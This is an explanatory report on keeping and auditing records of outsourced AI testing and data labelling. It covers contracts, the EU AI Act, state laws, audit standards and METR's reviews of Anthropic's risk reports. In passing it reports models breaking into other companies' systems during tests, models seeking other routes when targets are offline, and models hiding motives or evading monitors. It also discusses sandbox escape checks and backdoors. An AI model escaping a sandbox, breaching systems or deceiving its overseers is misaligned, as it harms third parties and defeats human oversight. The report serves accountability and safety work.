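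Defenders of these methods don't usually claim that a signature makes a statement true. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable." If Osier signs a claim about two experts, it can't later say it promised only one, or quietly replace the file after a complaint. It also has to commit to its account before it knows what other evidence will turn up, such as a subcontractor's invoice for half the hours.

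This is a good defence of signed records, but it doesn't show that the work itself is trustworthy. Accountability depends on someone discovering the truth while the signer can still be held responsible. Brack is bankrupt, so Larkfield could recover little even if Brack had signed a false report. If attackers control the signing system, the signature identifies the wrong party, but investigators still know which system to examine and can tell whether anyone changed the record after it entered the log.

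### Using these methods on old work

None of these methods could bring back Brack's transcripts. Larkfield could sign and log the spreadsheet and the invoices in October, which would protect them from then on, but doing so wouldn't prove that nobody had edited them since January. In general, these methods prevent future gaps but rarely repair old ones.

One case is a lost file that turns up again. If Brack had logged the hashes of its transcripts in January, and a former employee later found a copy on an old laptop, Larkfield could confirm within minutes that the copy was unaltered.

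Some steps in a pipeline also give exactly the same output every time. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using ordinary hash checks for steps such as preparing data, converting file formats and reducing a model's numerical precision, and reserving other methods for training. If the raw data, code and settings survive, an investigator can rerun such a step years later and compare the hashes. A match would show that the recorded procedure produces the surviving file, but not who ran it or when.

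Engineers often keep old checkpoints in case a training run crashes, and these may be useful in an audit. If a record of the data order also survives, a checker can rerun parts of the training from one checkpoint to the next. But the contractor wouldn't have committed to these checkpoints in advance, so the checker would have to consider whether someone had fabricated them later.

Finally, a developer that still has the old model can test it again, using protected hardware or a zero-knowledge proof to make the new result more credible. In Larkfield's case, a hash from January would connect the new score to the model Brack tested. Without that hash, Larkfield could document the new score well but would only believe, not know, that it had tested the same model.

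## Contracts and laws on keeping and handing over records

In January, Brack could have logged its hashes and given Larkfield a copy of its transcripts. Both steps take a little money and effort, so a contractor is unlikely to do them unless a contract or law requires it.

### Why the developer may not have the evidence

A developer that publishes a safety claim is responsible for it, even if someone else did the work. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, the state can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and up to $3 million for each later one. The act sets no penalty for a contractor whose false report led to the statement.

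The contractor usually has the evidence, and the developer can normally demand it only from firms it has a contract with. Larkfield has a contract with Osier but not with Osier's subcontractors. Even if Larkfield found out who the subcontractors were, they could refuse to help, and they may have promised Osier to keep the work confidential.

New York and Illinois both exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. If Larkfield repeated Brack's claim that no run had reached the internet, it might escape a penalty even if the claim was false. This gives developers less reason to collect records, although a court could find it unreasonable to repeat such a claim without asking for evidence. The New York act also leaves a developer free to argue that someone else caused the harm, but Larkfield would find it hard to blame Brack without Brack's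 transcripts.

### Contract terms that would have helped Larkfield

*AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner for manufacturers that buy AI systems, recommends several contract terms that would also suit a developer buying tests or labels.

A retention clause states which records the contractor must keep and for how long. The period should be longer than it usually takes to discover problems. Anthropic's first review missed the January incident, and its staff found it only in August. A contractor that kept records for only six months could have deleted the transcript by then.

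In Brack's case even a ten-year retention clause would have failed, because the company went bankrupt four months after the test and its cloud provider had made no commitment to Larkfield. A delivery clause would have worked better, requiring Brack to hand over the transcripts with its report and letting Larkfield withhold the final payment until it had opened the files. A retention clause also wouldn't have preserved earlier values from the host's control panel, which stores only the latest ones, so Larkfield would have had to require a change history as well.

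Foley & Lardner recommends that suppliers give notice of material changes before they affect production. If the host had emailed Larkfield before every change to the filter's threshold, the last email before 14 April would probably give the value for that day. But the emails would not include any change the host forgot to report. An automatic change history is better evidence, and Larkfield could check the emails against it.

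Audit rights let a developer inspect a contractor's records and systems. The guide suggests them for cases where inaccurate documentation contributes to a failure, but Larkfield needed a right it could use before anything went wrong. In January, an engineer could have checked from inside Brack's test network whether it had an internet connection. During the labelling, an inspector at Osier could have compared each annotator's answers with the final file, which would have shown whether two accounts had labelled each request.

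Larkfield needed a flow-down clause to bind the subcontractors. Such a clause obliges a contractor to put the same duties in its own contracts. Osier would have had to name its subcontractors, make them keep individual labels and let Larkfield inspect them. Larkfield should also have asked for the right to enforce those duties directly. Otherwise it would still depend on Osier to enforce them, and Osier might not want close scrutiny.

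A preservation clause suspends routine deletion after an incident. If the host had to copy its settings and logs within an hour of a serious complaint, a complaint on 14 April would let Larkfield know the threshold within hours of the user getting the instructions. The copy would be of little use if the complaint arrived in June, after several more changes.

The clause works only if the parties tell each other about incidents. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, advises companies to check whether their agreements with model providers, evaluation vendors and sandbox platforms require this. Without notice, a company may not know that it has anything to preserve, as happened to some companies affected by Anthropic's tests.

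The last term, handover on insolvency, is unreliable if it takes effect only on the day the company fails, even though it seems to suit Brack's bankruptcy. Brack might have had no staff left to copy the files, an administrator would have controlled its property, and courts in some countries restrict clauses triggered by insolvency. It would have been safer to store the transcripts from the start in an account that Larkfield owned, or with an escrow agent, a third party that releases files under agreed conditions. Larkfield could also have arranged for the cloud provider to warn it before deleting anything and to let it pay the bill.

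None of these terms guarantees a true record. If a contractor breaks its promise and destroys the only copy, the developer may be able to claim damages but still can't answer the auditor's question.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

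Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that puts it on the market under its own name, to prepare technical documentation. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the origin of the training data, the labelling procedures, the test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Article 18 requires the provider to keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

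Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) to keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. This duty covers only logs under their control, so it might not cover a log held only by an outside host.

Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Act's introductory recitals give model training, testing and evaluation as examples of what suppliers do, so a firm like Brack or Osier could be covered. But Article 25 sets no retention period for the supplier's records, and it doesn't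 override trade secrets.

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, keep the documentation up to date, and give it to the authorities on request. Annex XI lists further details to include, such as where the data came from and how it was filtered. The Act has no equivalent of Article 25 for dealings between these developers and the firms that test their models or label their data.

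The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers who sign it agree to keep their model documentation for ten years after release and records of serious incidents for at least five years.

The EU's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

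| Rule | Who must comply | How long to keep records | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | Providers of high-risk systems | 10 years | Postponed |
| Automatic logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | At least 6 months | Postponed |
| Written agreements (Article 25) | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | No period set | Postponed |
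| Model documentation (Article 53) | Developers of general-purpose models | No period set in the article | In force since August 2025 |
| Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | 10 years; 5 for serious incidents | Voluntary |

If Larkfield sold its model in the EU, Article 53 would apply to it. Brack's report would supply part of the required description of the tests, and Osier's labelling instructions would help describe the data. The article would not require Larkfield to obtain Brack's transcripts or the names of Osier's annotators.

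### If the documents are already missing

Several provisions of the Act let authorities take action when documents are missing or inadequate, but the Act does not explain how to reconstruct lost records or how much weight to give a reconstruction.

If a high-risk system's technical documentation isn't available, authorities can order the provider to correct the problem under Article 83. If the provider doesn't, the authorities can restrict the system or take it off the market. Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights ask for a technical test of a high-risk system when its documentation is insufficient. Article 92 gives the European Commission's AI Office a similar power to evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's information is insufficient.

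These are repeat tests, so they couldn't show whether one of Brack's runs reached the internet in January.

Article 18 of the Act also requires each member state to decide how documentation from the provider of a high-risk AI system will remain available if the provider goes bankrupt before the ten years are up. The rule doesn't cover a bankrupt contractor's files.

### Illinois, New York and California

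Three American states passed relevant laws or amendments in 2026. Of these, only Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to have an independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought it closer to an existing California law on frontier models.

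California added two laws on 9 September. The first regulates auditors, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains its text. The second concerns "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces its official summary.

| | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dates | In force January 2027; audits from January 2028 | In force January 2027 | Auditors must register from January 2029 |
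| Audits | Yearly for large developers | No duty | Rules for auditors, but no new duty to have an audit |
| Access to records | Auditor sees everything reasonably necessary | No auditor access rule | Auditor must report material gaps in access |
| Retention | Audit report: while a model is deployed, plus 5 years | Information redacted from published documents: 5 years | Auditor's supporting documents: at least 10 years |
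| Contractors | Audit covers controls over contractors' compliance | Developer describes its use of outside assessors | Auditors can't audit their own work |
| Records already missing | No rule | No rule | Auditor must disclose material gaps |

The main duties in the Illinois and New York laws apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Neither state gives an auditor or regulator an express right to enter a contractor's offices or demand its files.

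An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including whether it has written and followed its own safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor of Larkfield in 2028 might therefore ask for Brack's transcripts as "reasonably necessary" material, but that wouldn't help if Larkfield had never received them. The state can fine a developer that fails to have the audit or breaks its own framework, but the list of violations doesn't include losing a contractor's test records.

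The act also lets developers stop auditors from copying, removing or keeping material, and make them work on the premises. This protects secrets but leaves the auditor with little evidence of its own. If someone challenged the audit three years later and the developer had since lost the files, nobody could check what the auditor had seen.

California, by contrast, requires a registered auditor to keep the documents needed to show the basis of its results for at least ten years. Its rules cover audits of controls needed to comply with state law, so they probably don't govern an Illinois audit. But if an auditor wanted to use one set of papers for both states, the developer might forbid it to keep what California requires.

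Regulators may not see full audit reports either. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no Illinois body has an explicit right to an unredacted report. The state receives a redacted copy. However, the act exempts any unredacted reports the state holds from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected it to obtain some.

The incident-reporting rules would not have covered most of what happened in the 2026 tests. Illinois and New York require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but their definitions mostly require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Breaking into a company's database during a test would not normally qualify. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can qualify without injury, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

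New York could still tighten its rules, because the act lets the state's financial services department adopt regulations and consider additional reporting requirements. For now, developers must publish a summary of how extensively outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to publish or keep the evaluators' records.

California's AB 1405 has the most direct rule on missing evidence. An audit report must describe any matters the auditor didn't assess and "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". Larkfield's auditor would have to disclose the missing transcripts, but the law doesn't specify what conclusion the auditor may still reach. Licensed accountants can follow their own professional standards for the report instead.

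SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating verification organisations. Under an early version, courts in injury lawsuits would have presumed that developers had taken reasonable care if one of these organisations had certified their models. The summary of the final law includes neither this presumption nor a duty for developers to use the organisations.

### Anthropic's requirements for testers

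Developers can set conditions much faster than legislatures can. Anthropic has asked every organisation testing its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (published on 31 August 2026). No law requires these practices.

By default, testers should run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection should be to the model, and testers should check that this is so before every evaluation. They should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Before the real runs begin, they should confirm that each exercise can be solved, because models often look for other routes when a target is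 offline.

Prompts should state which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic wants testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has misconfigured the network, the claim is false, but the instruction still applies. A monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during each run. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

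These practices address the faults behind the summer's breaches, but they would be much less useful to an investigator who arrived after the records were gone. Under the published list, testers must check the sandbox, but they don't have to keep the results, the network settings or the transcripts, or give any of these to Anthropic. Anthropic's private contracts may require both. If Brack had followed only the published practices, its test would have been safer, but its cloud provider would still have deleted the transcripts in May.

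As of early November 2026, we had found no comparable public list from OpenAI, Google or Meta. OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations comes closest, but it only recommends what evaluators should report.

Developers have also given outsiders access that no law required. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and see non-public information for its first Frontier Risk Report. Such voluntary access can go further than an Illinois audit will, but the developer can usually withdraw or narrow it the next time.

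### The case against keeping everything

An attacker could steal any stored transcript. In May 2026 METR accidentally exposed a way to query its database through a public transcript viewer. The database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but some outputs from sensitive models had got in by mistake. Attackers were probing METR's systems at the time. METR took the faulty service down during the attack, then put it back online without noticing the bug. It learned of the bug from an independent researcher. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug or read any non-public data.

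The incident is a good reason to delete data nobody needs, but less of a reason to avoid keeping archives, because the exposed data was in a live database connected to a public website. A contractor could encrypt old transcripts, store them offline and give the key to someone else. The transcripts would be slower to search, but that matters little for records an investigator might need once in five years.

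Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit access. Transcripts from an unreleased model can reveal its abilities and its hidden reasoning, and a testing firm may work for several competitors. Foley & Lardner suggests escrow, a third-party security review or different levels of disclosure when a supplier can't share details directly. An escrow agent could hold Brack's transcripts and release them only to an auditor that both companies had accepted. This would cost more than giving Larkfield a copy, but it would suit a tester that wants to keep its methods secret from its customer.

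European data-protection law doesn't allow companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it. This includes users' conversations, which can contain medical or financial details, and files on who labelled what, which record individual workers' performance. Many checks don't require names, though. Osier could have given each annotator a random code and stored the list of names separately. Larkfield could then have seen whether two different accounts had labelled each request without learning whose they were. An auditor would still need the list to find out whether the annotators were experts.

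Industry usually complains about cost. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed an early version of AB 1405, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had warned that audits are costly and that the industry is still developing. Storage is cheap. If Brack's transcripts came to 10 gigabytes and storage cost two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping them would cost $2.40 a year. The expensive work is removing confidential details, controlling access and answering auditors' questions, which a small firm may have no staff to do.

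A flow-down clause can make this worse by passing a large developer's obligations to a firm with ten employees. If small testers leave the market, developers will have fewer outside testers to choose from. The developer could relieve them by paying for the archive and holding it, but then the company with the most to lose from an embarrassing transcript would control the only copy. For tests that affect a release decision, it seems worth paying an escrow agent to hold a second copy.

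Keeping records achieves little if nobody reads them. Lowenstein Sandler calls logs that no one queries "archaeology." Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. The stored transcripts let it identify the models' breaches of other companies' systems, but only months after they happened.

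## Accepting work with missing papers in auditing and safety-critical industries

Larkfield's auditor has to reach a conclusion without Brack's transcripts or the names of Osier's annotators, and none of the AI laws explains how. Nurses, drug inspectors and accountants often learn the rule "if it was not documented, it was not done." The formal standards in accounting, nuclear power and aviation are mostly more flexible, and parts of them would suit AI work.

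### The case for and against the documentation rule

The rule assumes that people nearly always record the work they do and that the records nearly always survive. If both are true, a gap is strong evidence. Its strength is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{no record} \mid \text{not done})}{P(\text{no record} \mid \text{done})}$$

Suppose that nurses on a ward record 98% of the doses they give and never record a dose they didn't give. A missing entry is then 50 times as likely (1/0.02) when a dose wasn't given as when it was.

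The ratio is about 1 for Brack because the cloud provider deleted the transcripts over unpaid bills and would have done so whatever they contained. The loss is therefore not evidence of whether a run reached the internet. Osier's refusal to name its subcontractors is more informative because Osier chose it. If 80% of firms that had skipped the second expert would refuse, and 20% of honest firms would too, the refusal multiplies the odds of a skipped check by four.

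The best argument for the strict rule is that a contractor gains nothing by losing a record, and this argument holds even when the ratio is 1. If auditors always gave contractors the benefit of the doubt when records were missing, a tester that discovered a breach in its own transcripts would do better to lose them than to hand them over, and careful record-keepers would be the firms most likely to get caught.

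Courts have used similar reasoning for centuries. In the 1722 English case *Armory v Delamirie*, a goldsmith kept the stones from a jewel that a chimney sweep's boy had brought him. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. Courts can be more lenient when nobody meant to hide anything. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive its opponent of them.

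The obvious objection is that the rule treats missing proof as proof of failure. A firm's inability to show that its runs stayed offline doesn't establish that one reached the internet. The rule also rewards paperwork, since Osier could satisfy it with a spreadsheet that had two invented sets of initials beside every label, while an honest firm whose server had burned down would fail. Forging a record is fraud and therefore riskier than losing one, but that risk deters forgery only if someone checks the records that do exist.

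Applied to Larkfield, both the strict rule and its opposite go wrong:

| Statement | Under the strict rule | With the benefit of the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 62% | Larkfield withdraws the score, even if a repeat agrees with it | Larkfield keeps the score, even if Brack made it up |
| Two experts checked each label | Larkfield discards 40,000 labels that may be accurate | Larkfield goes on claiming a check that may never have happened |
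| The weapons filter is active | No effect, because the auditor can test the filter | No effect |
| No run reached the internet | Larkfield treats the test as a breach without evidence of one | Larkfield repeats the claim, and any victim may never hear of the intrusion |

Each view treats what the auditor should believe and what Larkfield should do as a single question. The auditor can decline to accept a claim and still not say it is false, and Larkfield can relabel its data as a precaution without accusing Osier of anything.

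When the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, drafted its standard for accountants' own working papers, it borrowed from a California law under which missing papers create a rebuttable presumption that the auditor didn't do the work. The final standard, now called AS 1215, dropped the presumption but still requires an auditor whose papers are incomplete to produce "persuasive other evidence". A spoken explanation isn't enough by itself, though it can clarify written evidence. By that standard, a former Brack employee's memory of a closed network could help explain a surviving settings file but couldn't replace it.

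### How financial auditors deal with gaps

ISA 500, one of the International Standards on Auditing used in many countries, gives auditors a rough ranking of evidence. Evidence from an independent outside source is usually more reliable than evidence from the client, documents are more reliable than spoken statements, and originals are more reliable than copies. Evidence the auditor gathers directly is more reliable than evidence the auditor infers. The cloud provider's bills to Brack are therefore better evidence of how much computing Brack used than Brack's invoices to Larkfield, and both are better than someone's memory.

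Auditors normally write to a client's customer to confirm that it owes the client money. If the customer doesn't reply, ISA 505 requires them to try alternative procedures, such as looking for a later payment or the shipping papers. If these provide enough evidence, the missing reply doesn't affect the audit opinion. Larkfield's auditor could likewise ask the cloud provider for Brack's network bill. Such bills usually show how much data left the account but not where it went, so a very large figure would be suspicious, but a small one wouldn't rule out a problem with the runs.

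ISA 530, the standard on sampling, contains a limited version of the documentation rule. If the papers for a sampled item are lost and the auditor has no suitable alternative, the auditor must count the item as an error. Suppose an auditor samples 100 test runs to see whether a person reviewed each one. One run had no review. Four have no surviving file, and the auditor looks for other evidence but finds none. The auditor counts five failures, so the tester gains nothing by losing the four files. The count helps the auditor decide how far to rely on the tester's reviews, but it isn't a finding that somebody skipped the four undocumented ones.

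Companies also outsource work such as payroll, and their auditors can't inspect every supplier. ISA 402 lets them use a report by the supplier's own auditor. A type 1 report covers whether the supplier had suitable controls in place on a particular date, while a type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period. A type 2 report on Brack for January could have shown that its staff routinely checked the network before each test, but it would have been weak evidence about any one run. These reports can also exclude the supplier's subcontractors, so a report on Osier might have left out the people who did the labelling.

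If the evidence is still inadequate, the auditor chooses an opinion under ISA 705. The choice depends on whether the problem is material, meaning large enough to influence readers' decisions, and whether it is pervasive, which roughly means that it undermines the accounts as a whole:

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has evidence of an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
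| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion, "except for the possible effects" of the gap | Disclaimer, meaning no opinion |

An auditor therefore can't give an adverse opinion just because evidence is missing, only when there is evidence that something is wrong. This answers the main objection to the documentation rule.

ISA 705 also treats withheld evidence more severely than lost evidence. If managers block a check, the auditor must ask them to allow it and, if they refuse, report the refusal to the people who oversee them. If the possible effects on the accounts are pervasive, the auditor must resign where that is practicable and lawful. The refusal may also change the auditor's view of the risk of fraud. Brack's bankruptcy resembles a loss of evidence, whereas Osier's refusal is closer to withholding it.

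### Nuclear parts without nuclear paperwork

A factory that makes safety parts for American nuclear plants normally has to follow a special quality programme and document it. Many ordinary suppliers have no such programme, but a plant can still use their parts through commercial-grade dedication, which US regulations define in 10 CFR Part 21. The buyer, or an outside firm acting for it, works out what the part must do in an emergency and identifies its critical characteristics, the properties that, once verified, give reasonable assurance that it will do its job. For a relay, these might include its dimensions, the voltage at which it closes and whether it still works during earthquake-like shaking.

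A 1988 guide from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, described four ways to verify these properties. The buyer can test the part after delivery, survey the supplier's controls, watch the work at the factory, or rely on the past performance of the part and its supplier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the guide in 1989 with conditions. One was that the buyer could rely on a good track record only if it had also confirmed that the maker controls changes to its product. Similarly, an excellent record at a firm that hosts AI models would mean little if staff could change a filter without telling anyone.

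Part 21 excludes parts from dedication if they need inspection during manufacture because the buyer can't verify one or more critical characteristics afterwards. Software is also hard to verify afterwards, since no practical set of tests covers every state of a program. The institute's 1996 guide to digital equipment therefore added a category called dependability, which the buyer assesses partly by examining how the supplier developed the product. This made process records necessary again for software, although dedication was supposed to replace them.

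### Creusot Forge and AOG Technics

In 2016 the French company Areva found irregularities in the manufacturing files of Creusot Forge, its plant for heavy reactor parts. In some files, manufacturing details or test results were inconsistent, altered or missing. By early counts, about 400 files were suspect, the oldest from the 1960s, and about 50 of them covered parts in French reactors then in service.

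Areva first reviewed files that staff had marked with bars, then extended the review to unmarked ones. In 2017 the French nuclear regulator, ASN, required the operator, EDF, to review the files for all Creusot Forge parts in each reactor before restarting it after its next refuelling. The wider review avoided the mistake in Anthropic's first search for breaches, which covered only the runs that staff already considered risky.

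ASN didn't automatically reject a part because its file was bad. The most serious case was a steam generator at the Fessenheim 2 reactor. The forge hadn't cut enough metal from the end of the ingot, where impurities collect, and the file sent to ASN left this out. ASN suspended the generator's test certificate in July 2016, and the reactor stayed shut until 2018, when ASN accepted EDF's justification based on further tests and calculations.

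The forge also made the top and bottom of the Flamanville 3 reactor vessel from steel that contained too much carbon in places. Areva couldn't cut up the real parts, so it tested pieces of similar ones. In 2017 ASN accepted the bottom with extra inspections. It refused to accept the top for the reactor's full life because EDF couldn't inspect it adequately. ASN required EDF to replace the top by 2024, then extended the deadline to the end of the first operating cycle.

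AOG Technics, a British parts dealer, sold aircraft engine parts with forged certificates. The fraud came to light in 2023, after maintenance staff at TAP Air Portugal noticed that a supposedly new part looked worn. By that October, CFM, which makes the most affected type of engine, had traced suspect parts to 126 engines. The European aviation regulator, EASA, advised operators to ask the firm named on each certificate whether it had issued the document. If it hadn't, they should quarantine the part, or replace it if it was already in an engine. AOG's director pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in 2025.

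Many of these parts may have been sound. But a false certificate left engineers unsure who had made a part and how long it had been in use, and they can't measure all the hidden wear in used metal without destroying it. For small parts, it was much cheaper to fit a certified replacement than to prove the old one was safe. EDF had far more reason to test, since replacing a large reactor component can take years.

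Both cases also show the limits of the documentation rule. AOG's parts had certificates and Creusot Forge had files, so a reviewer who checked only that the papers existed would have accepted all the parts from both companies.

### What carries over to AI

Dedication would suit AI work whose important properties are known and measurable after delivery:

| Work | What the buyer can measure | What it can't measure afterwards |
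|---|---|---|
| Data labelling | Error rate against new expert labels | Whether two people checked each label |
| Test environment | Whether it has an internet connection now | Whether it had one in January |
| Safety filter | Share of known kinds of harmful request that it blocks | How it handles attacks nobody has thought of |
| Attack testing | Whether the reported attacks work | Whether better testers would have found more |
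| Model training | Scores on chosen tests | Hidden behaviour that a rare input triggers |

Larkfield could dedicate Osier's labels by setting a maximum error rate for weapons requests and checking a large enough sample. It wouldn't need to know whether two experts had reviewed each label, just as a plant that has tested a relay doesn't need to know who assembled it. But if Larkfield has promised customers a two-expert check, accurate labels alone wouldn't fulfill that promise.

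Training and attack testing are more like the parts that Part 21 excludes. A buyer can't list the critical characteristics of a thorough attack test, because the test is meant to find weaknesses nobody has listed. Having better testers repeat it would be useful, but that would be new work rather than acceptance of the old. For model training, Larkfield would need evidence about the process as well as test results, as the nuclear industry does for software.

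Testing a substitute is also riskier in AI than in steelmaking. Two forgings made by the same process usually have similar properties, although the tests must still cover variation between them. If a contractor planted a backdoor in one model, tests on a similar model trained on clean data would not detect it.

The practice of replacing undocumented work transfers well to AI development when the work is cheap to redo. If experts cost $60 an hour and each check takes 30 seconds, checking all 40,000 labels twice would cost about $40,000. Larkfield might find this cheaper than a long dispute with Osier. It would then have to retrain the filter, and the new labels wouldn't change the protection users had received since March.

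### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to describe how much confidence an audit provides. Three of its authors work at METR. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but they give an idea of the effort involved:

| Level | Typical evidence and access | Estimated cost | Effect of Larkfield's missing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to months; testing through an interface; interviews; written company statements | $300,000–600,000 | The auditor can finish, but takes much of Larkfield's account of its contractors on trust |
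| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of training and testing logs; some training data; repeats of some internal tests | $1 million or more | The auditor can repeat Brack's test but has no logs to show how Brack ran it |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, data and staff; continuous monitoring; cryptographic records | Several million dollars a year | Out of reach for the old work |
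| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access by several independent teams; surprise inspections; hardware checks | Several million dollars a year | Out of reach for the old work |

At AAL-1, an auditor can find glaring contradictions between a company's policies and its documents. It can't tell whether staff did what the documents say, so it couldn't establish whether Osier used two experts. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can find carelessness or selective reporting in the areas it samples. It assumes that those areas are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

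Contractor records could undermine that assumption at Larkfield. Suppose the developer has logs for all 20 evaluations it ran itself but none for Brack's test. An auditor could sample the 20 and find them all in order, but this would show little about the one evaluation that a different firm ran on a different network. An honest report would exclude Brack's test from the AAL-2 conclusion.

The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were not feasible when the paper came out in January 2026. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if investment began soon. Both levels depend on monitoring and secure records kept during the work, so even unlimited access in October couldn't raise the January test to AAL-3. Larkfield could aim for a higher level only for work it commissions from now on.

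The levels describe whole audits, but Larkfield's auditor would do better to state the basis for each claim separately, because the evidence for the current filter is much better than the evidence about Osier's annotators. A single label would either understate the evidence for the filter (AAL-1) or overstate the evidence about the annotators (AAL-2). The paper's proposal that findings should lapse when their assumptions fail also makes sense at this scale. For example, a conclusion about the filter should lapse the next time someone changes its threshold.

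### What METR took on trust

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are good examples of outsiders disclosing what they couldn't check. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with Anthropic that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed little risk of catastrophic sabotage. Some of the evidence came from an "assurance checklist", in which METR asked Anthropic to confirm facts that METR's assessment depended on. One was that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability. Another was that METR had seen the model's original written reasoning, not a summary.

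METR couldn't publish the answers. To check them, it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak support. If a quarter of the relevant staff knew of a problem, a randomly chosen interviewee would be unaware of it 75% of the time. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4 compared with earlier models.

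In one checklist answer, Anthropic first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A company can give a wrong answer in good faith, so a written statement is much more useful if the reviewer can ask follow-up questions, and nobody can now ask Brack how it knew that no run had reached the internet.

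METR also acknowledged that it had to assume good faith for many claims and that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer trying to game the review. The review is closest to AAL-1 as defined in *Frontier AI Auditing*, even though METR saw private material.

In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* marks objections that METR dropped or softened because of private correspondence, so readers can see where its judgement depends on evidence they don't have. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for ones that might encourage a model to seek power, but the scan failed on 4% of them. Anthropic had people do a basic review of those, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty. This was an alternative procedure like those financial auditors use.

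Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its tests of covert sabotage was flawed and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments. METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

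METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a small staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion because of its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone.

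METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. This is the documentation rule's mistake on a small scale, since it treats no answer as a "no." After Anthropic proposed changes, METR updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR no longer objected to how the company presented the evidence but still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

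Outside reviewers have since gained better access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This access could provide much of the direct evidence needed for AAL-2, but it might not include the records of Anthropic's contractors.

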